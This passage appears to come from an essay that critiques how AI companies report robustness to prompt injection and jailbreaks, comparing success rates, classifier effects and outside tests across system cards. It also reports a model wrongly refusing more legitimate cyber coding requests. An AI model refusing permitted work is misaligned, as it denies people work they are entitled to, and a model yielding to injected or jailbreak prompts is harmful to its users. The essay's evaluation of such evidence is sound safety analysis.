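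The safeguards help when this model operates a computer, but an attacker who keeps trying still succeeds more often than not. About a fifth of the cases must have been much harder to attack than the rest, because if every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost always succeed.

Comparing figures from different cards is riskier, even when the cards come from the same company. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's summary of the card for Claude Fable 5, gives success rates for adaptive prompt injections in coding of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Both rates are higher than the 0% for the older Opus 4.6, but this doesn't show that the newer models are weaker, because the attacks or the coding environment may have changed between the two tests. The comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is safer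 because both figures appear in the same card.

Readers also need to know what the 0.41% is a percentage of. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is very robust. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and each attempt has the same, independent chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time.

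An external benchmark avoids some of these problems because its designers choose the attacks and can run them on several companies' models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. This result supports a ranking of the models tested, but the ranking could change if attackers adapted their prompts to each model.

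Many robustness claims do not adequately address effects on ordinary use, but Anthropic reports one such effect for Claude Sonnet 5. In tests of cyber-related coding requests, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also wrongly refused more legitimate ones. A reader who saw only the first result would think the model had simply improved. The wrongful refusals might matter more to a security firm that uses the model to test its own software.

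Google has disclosed less, at least in the reports that outsiders have examined. Gemini 2.5 Pro received low STREAM scores, and the forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* says that a Google DeepMind report contained almost no information about the company's safeguards against biological misuse. The post says that OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, gave decent evidence that their safeguards were fairly robust. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report dates from June 2025, so it is poor evidence of Google's current practice. The leaderboard's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are newer, but they come from outside testers and show how the safeguards performed, not how Google describes them.

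A company's own tests are hard to compare with outside ones. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Timm and colleagues tested Sol with 1,500 combinations of jailbreak techniques and found no universal jailbreak for cyberattacks.

Both results can be correct. OpenAI presents its figure as evidence of better training of the model itself, so it may have tested the model without the classifiers that protect the deployed system. Timm and colleagues attacked the model through OpenAI's public interface, where the classifiers could have stopped many attacks. The tests also used different prompts and definitions of success. A jailbreak that worked on 41% of requests would look serious in OpenAI's test but would fall well short of the leaderboard's 75% rule. To compare the figures, readers would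 need results for the same prompts with the classifiers on and off, scored by the same judge.

OpenAI also bases its claim that Astra is significantly more robust than Sol on a program in which internal and external testers look for jailbreaks and the company fixes what they find. These fixes make the product safer but make the evidence harder to interpret. Like any changed defense, the repaired system needs to be tested with new adaptive attacks, and OpenAI should state in the card which results were obtained before the repairs and which after.
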